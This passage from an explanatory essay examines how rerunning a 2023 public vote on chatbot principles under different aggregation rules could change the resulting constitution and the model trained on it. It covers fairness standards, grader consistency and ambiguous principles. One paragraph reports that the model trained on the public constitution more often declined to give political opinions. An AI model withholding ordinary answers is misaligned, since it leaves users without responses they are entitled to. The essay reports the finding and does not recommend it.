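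The voting method can also change how people respond to the way a vote is described. In *The framing of elections*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025) described the same kind of election as either a competition or a form of cooperation. Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option, the competitive description made egalitarian options less likely to win, mainly because some voters switched to the option that paid them most. It had no such effect under approval voting. Nobody had money at stake in the chatbot vote, so the same effect may not occur there, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that people would vote the same way under every rule.

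A different rule could also have changed what people wrote, and a rerun cannot show this because it can only select from the statements people submitted. A protection that only group B wants has almost no chance under GAC, so a member of B who knew the rule would have had little reason to propose one, even though the same proposal could win a place under the Method of Equal Shares.

Organizers using a proportional rule would probably have wanted Polis to show different statements too, since its formula does not select for the comparisons that such a rule uses. A rule that encouraged people to propose more statements could also have led them to answer fewer. Across his 119 conversations, Gelauff found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements people wrote, and that they answered more of them when the number seemed achievable.

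A new experiment could test how much the announced rule affects votes. Researchers could give everyone the same 40 statements, telling a random half that their votes will be aggregated with GAC and the other half that they will be aggregated with a proportional rule with ten places. To detect a drop in one statement's agree rate from 85% to 80%, they would need about 900 votes on it in each half, or about 1,800 participants in total, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They would need more participants if they tested all 40 statements separately.

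### Fairness needs a standard

A rerun can show who gains and who loses when the rule changes, but people can still disagree about which list is fairer. In this invented example, 65% of participants are in group A and 35% are in group B, and the table shows how much of each list the average member of each group agrees with.

| Invented list | Group A | Group B | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
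| From the agree rate | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| From lowest group agreement | 85% | 82% | 84% |

Rerunning the votes more carefully would not settle which list is better. People who want as much agreement as possible, with each person counting equally, will prefer the list from the agree rate, while those who think a constitution should be about equally acceptable to both groups will prefer the other.

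Some comparisons are also circular. PAV selects the list with the highest PAV score, so its list will score at least as high as the GAC list on that measure whatever the votes are, as long as the search finds the best list. A higher score confirms that the code works but doesn't show that PAV is fairer. A comparison is more informative if it uses a standard that none of the rules maximizes, such as the share of the list that the least satisfied tenth of participants agree with, and if the analyst chooses that standard before seeing the results.

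Another approach is to judge the procedure instead of the list. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that principles for AI should come from a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept the outcome even if they disagree with some of the principles. Huang and colleagues suggest their method is a step toward such a process, because every participant was equally able to express their views and vote.

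This argument does not favor GAC over the other rules, since people would have had the same opportunity to vote under any of them. It does count against choosing a rule after seeing which list each one produces, because whoever chooses can then pick the list they like. Anyone doing a rerun could do this. Reruns therefore seem better used to choose a rule for the next consultation than to declare that the last one should have had a different result.

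Evidence from participants can help too. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran the randomized trial that Gelauff cites. It compared three ways to condense an online discussion into a few comments for policymakers:

- Polis's own summary, which depends on its opinion groups. As *Representation with Incomplete Votes* explains, Polis looks for comments that distinguish each group from the others.
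- A summary from an algorithm inspired by social choice theory, which aims to represent every perspective.
- A summary from an algorithm inspired by abstract argumentation, which studies which claims conflict with which. It aims to ensure that the comments within each perspective do not contradict each other. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) develops a method of this general kind.

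The social choice algorithm consistently did better than Polis at making participants feel that a summary represented their concerns. The thesis's abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the advantage, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement would be large enough to matter to organizers. The abstract also reports no separate result for the argumentation algorithm. Venkat thinks the social choice method needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real consultations.

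The result suggests that the advantages of proportional rules are not purely theoretical, but it does not show that they would produce a better constitution than GAC. The trial compared the social choice algorithm with a different part of Polis, its summary, which emphasizes what divides the groups, while GAC looks for what they share. Feeling represented is also only one aspect of fairness, since people may feel well represented by a list that covers their own concerns and ignores everyone else's.

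A similar trial on the chatbot votes would be fairly cheap because it would not require training a model. Researchers could recruit a new sample and randomly assign each person to see the statements unique to one rule's list. Showing the complete lists would be less useful, since lists that share 100 of their 112 statements would look almost the same.

The researchers could also ask what people think of the rules themselves. Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2023) had 120 people vote using majority voting, a form of approval voting, score voting and a modified Borda count to study how legitimate each method seemed to them. Legitimacy also matters for AI consultations, because people may accept principles they dislike if they trust how organizers counted the votes.

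### From a different list to a different model

No one appears to have trained a model on a list from a rerun. The closest evidence is the original experiment, which compared a model trained on Anthropic's constitution with one trained on a constitution that shared only about half of its concepts. The two models still performed about equally well on most tests.

One of the differences was also hard to predict from the text. On a benchmark of political opinions, the answers of the model trained on the public constitution were 2–3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. A model trained on principles the public chose therefore does not necessarily answer as the public would.

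A rerun might change the training only slightly, by a rough calculation. In Constitutional AI, the grader model applies one randomly chosen principle to each pair of responses, so each of the 75 principles is used in about 1.3% of the comparisons. If a rerun replaced ten principles, about 13% of the comparisons would use a new one. If the old and new principles led to the same choice 70% of the time, only about 4% of the grader's choices would change. Those changes could still have a noticeable effect if they were concentrated on one kind of request, such as requests for scary stories.

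Models also follow some principles better than others. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 495 possible rules from several sources, including the 2023 vote, and narrowed them down to 185. From the public's statements, they kept only those that participants had most agreed or most disagreed with. They turned each rule into a principle, had a language model use it to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, and compared its choices with the responses people had preferred. The model's choices matched people's preferences better when the principle described a quality to seek, such as choosing the most reliable response, than when it described one to avoid, such as choosing the least unreliable response.

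After training, the pattern reversed, and the models did well on the negative principles but struggled with the positive ones. More than half of the principles in the public constitution are positive, so a rerun that replaced one positive principle with another might change the text without changing the model much. The organizers' rewording could also matter as much as the votes. "The AI should be honest" and "The AI should not lie" express nearly the same idea, but a model might follow one more closely than the other.

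Kyrychenko and colleagues also reduced an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15, using a statistical method that groups related principles and removes redundant ones. The model trained on the short version still performed strongly on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning and mathematical abilities. This suggests that many constitutions are very repetitive, so adding or removing a few statements may have no measurable effect. However, the method picked the 15 principles for being informative, and a random selection might have done worse. Safety benchmarks would also miss many things participants asked for, such as friendliness.

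Results also vary with the interpreter used to apply the principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* compared ways of applying the same principles and found that a language model that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote over the separate principles only 73% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. Rewriting and filtering the principles raised agreement to 78%.

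The same study also had different models apply a single principle to the same pair of responses, which is closer to what the grader does in Constitutional AI. When two models both thought the principle applied, they favored the same response about 72% of the time. A model that repeated the task made the same choice about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore noise, but some came from real differences in how the models read the principle.

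Language models generated these principles to explain people's preferences, and the study did not train models on them, so the figures may not apply exactly to the public constitution. Still, changing the grader could easily alter more choices than changing the aggregation rule. The grader's random errors partly cancel out over many training examples, while a new principle pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the errors should matter less than these figures suggest.

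A reanalyst who cannot train a model can still test whether the new rule would change the training data. They can have one grader apply the old and new lists to the same pairs of responses, running each list twice. If the choices differ more between the lists than between two runs of the same list, the new rule would change the data. Finding out whether it would also change the finished model's behavior requires training.

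### Agreeing on words and on cases

A rerun can't show whether people who agreed with a statement meant the same thing by it, because their votes are identical under every aggregation rule. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to implement it. For example, two people might both agree that the AI should be respectful. When a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, one might think a frank answer is the most respectful, while the other would want the AI to be gentle.

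This would be an even greater problem if vague statements were more popular because everyone could read their own meaning into them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between ambiguity and support across groups in its four Polis conversations, though none was about AI. The method is to write a set of concrete cases and ask raters whether a statement permits or prohibits each one. If x is the average share of raters who think the statement permits a case, the disagreement on that case is:

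disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The result is 0 if the raters are unanimous and 1 if they split evenly. The statement's ambiguity is the average result over all the cases. Suppose ten raters consider the rule about respect. Five think it permits harsh criticism of the poem, which gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. One thinks it permits mocking the user's religion, which gives 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The statement's ambiguity over these two cases is 0.68.

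The researchers had expected vague wording to attract support by postponing disagreements. They also examined a British experiment in which an AI system wrote statements meant to express common ground among four or five people. When the statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. So vagueness seems to have weakened the support of people who already agreed without winning over opponents. A Polis vote would not fully show this loss, because strong and slight agreement both count as "Agree".

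These findings give some reason to doubt that vague statements alone explain why the 2023 participants agreed so much. They are not conclusive, because a language model simulated the raters, and its scores matched people's only moderately in the test on university speech policies. The researchers did not check the Polis scores against human judgments or adjust for other differences between the statements, such as length.

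If ambiguity and support are unrelated, a popular statement is about as likely to be ambiguous as an unpopular one. A high GAC therefore would not show that people have the same behavior in mind, even if GAC measured support perfectly.

Participants could also agree on each principle separately but disagree about what to do when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and did not give more weight to principles people might consider more important. A rerun may show that honesty and kindness are selected under every rule, but it would not show what the model should do when the honest answer is unkind.

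The most direct solution is to ask people about specific cases. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior before they vote, or having them judge whether particular responses are appropriate. Researchers could test the principles that pass under every aggregation rule this way. If most people who support a principle also choose the same responses, they agree on how a chatbot should behave, but if they split evenly, their votes mainly reflect approval of the wording.

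### Checking a published reanalysis

Readers can use these questions to judge a reanalysis of the 2023 votes or of a similar consultation:

- Did the analysts reproduce the organizers' original scores before trying a new rule?
- Did they choose the rules, opinion groups and treatment of blanks before seeing the results?
- Did they compare lists of the same length and merge similar statements in the same way for each?
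- Is the difference between rules larger than the sampling error?
- Did they publish their code and the text of every statement that enters or leaves the list?
- If they call a rule fairer, what standard did they use, and was the rule certain to do well on it?
- If they claim that the public would have chosen differently, did anyone actually vote under the new rule?
- If they claim that a model would behave differently, did they train one, or at least have a grader compare the lists?
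- If they claim that people agree on a principle, did they test this on specific cases?
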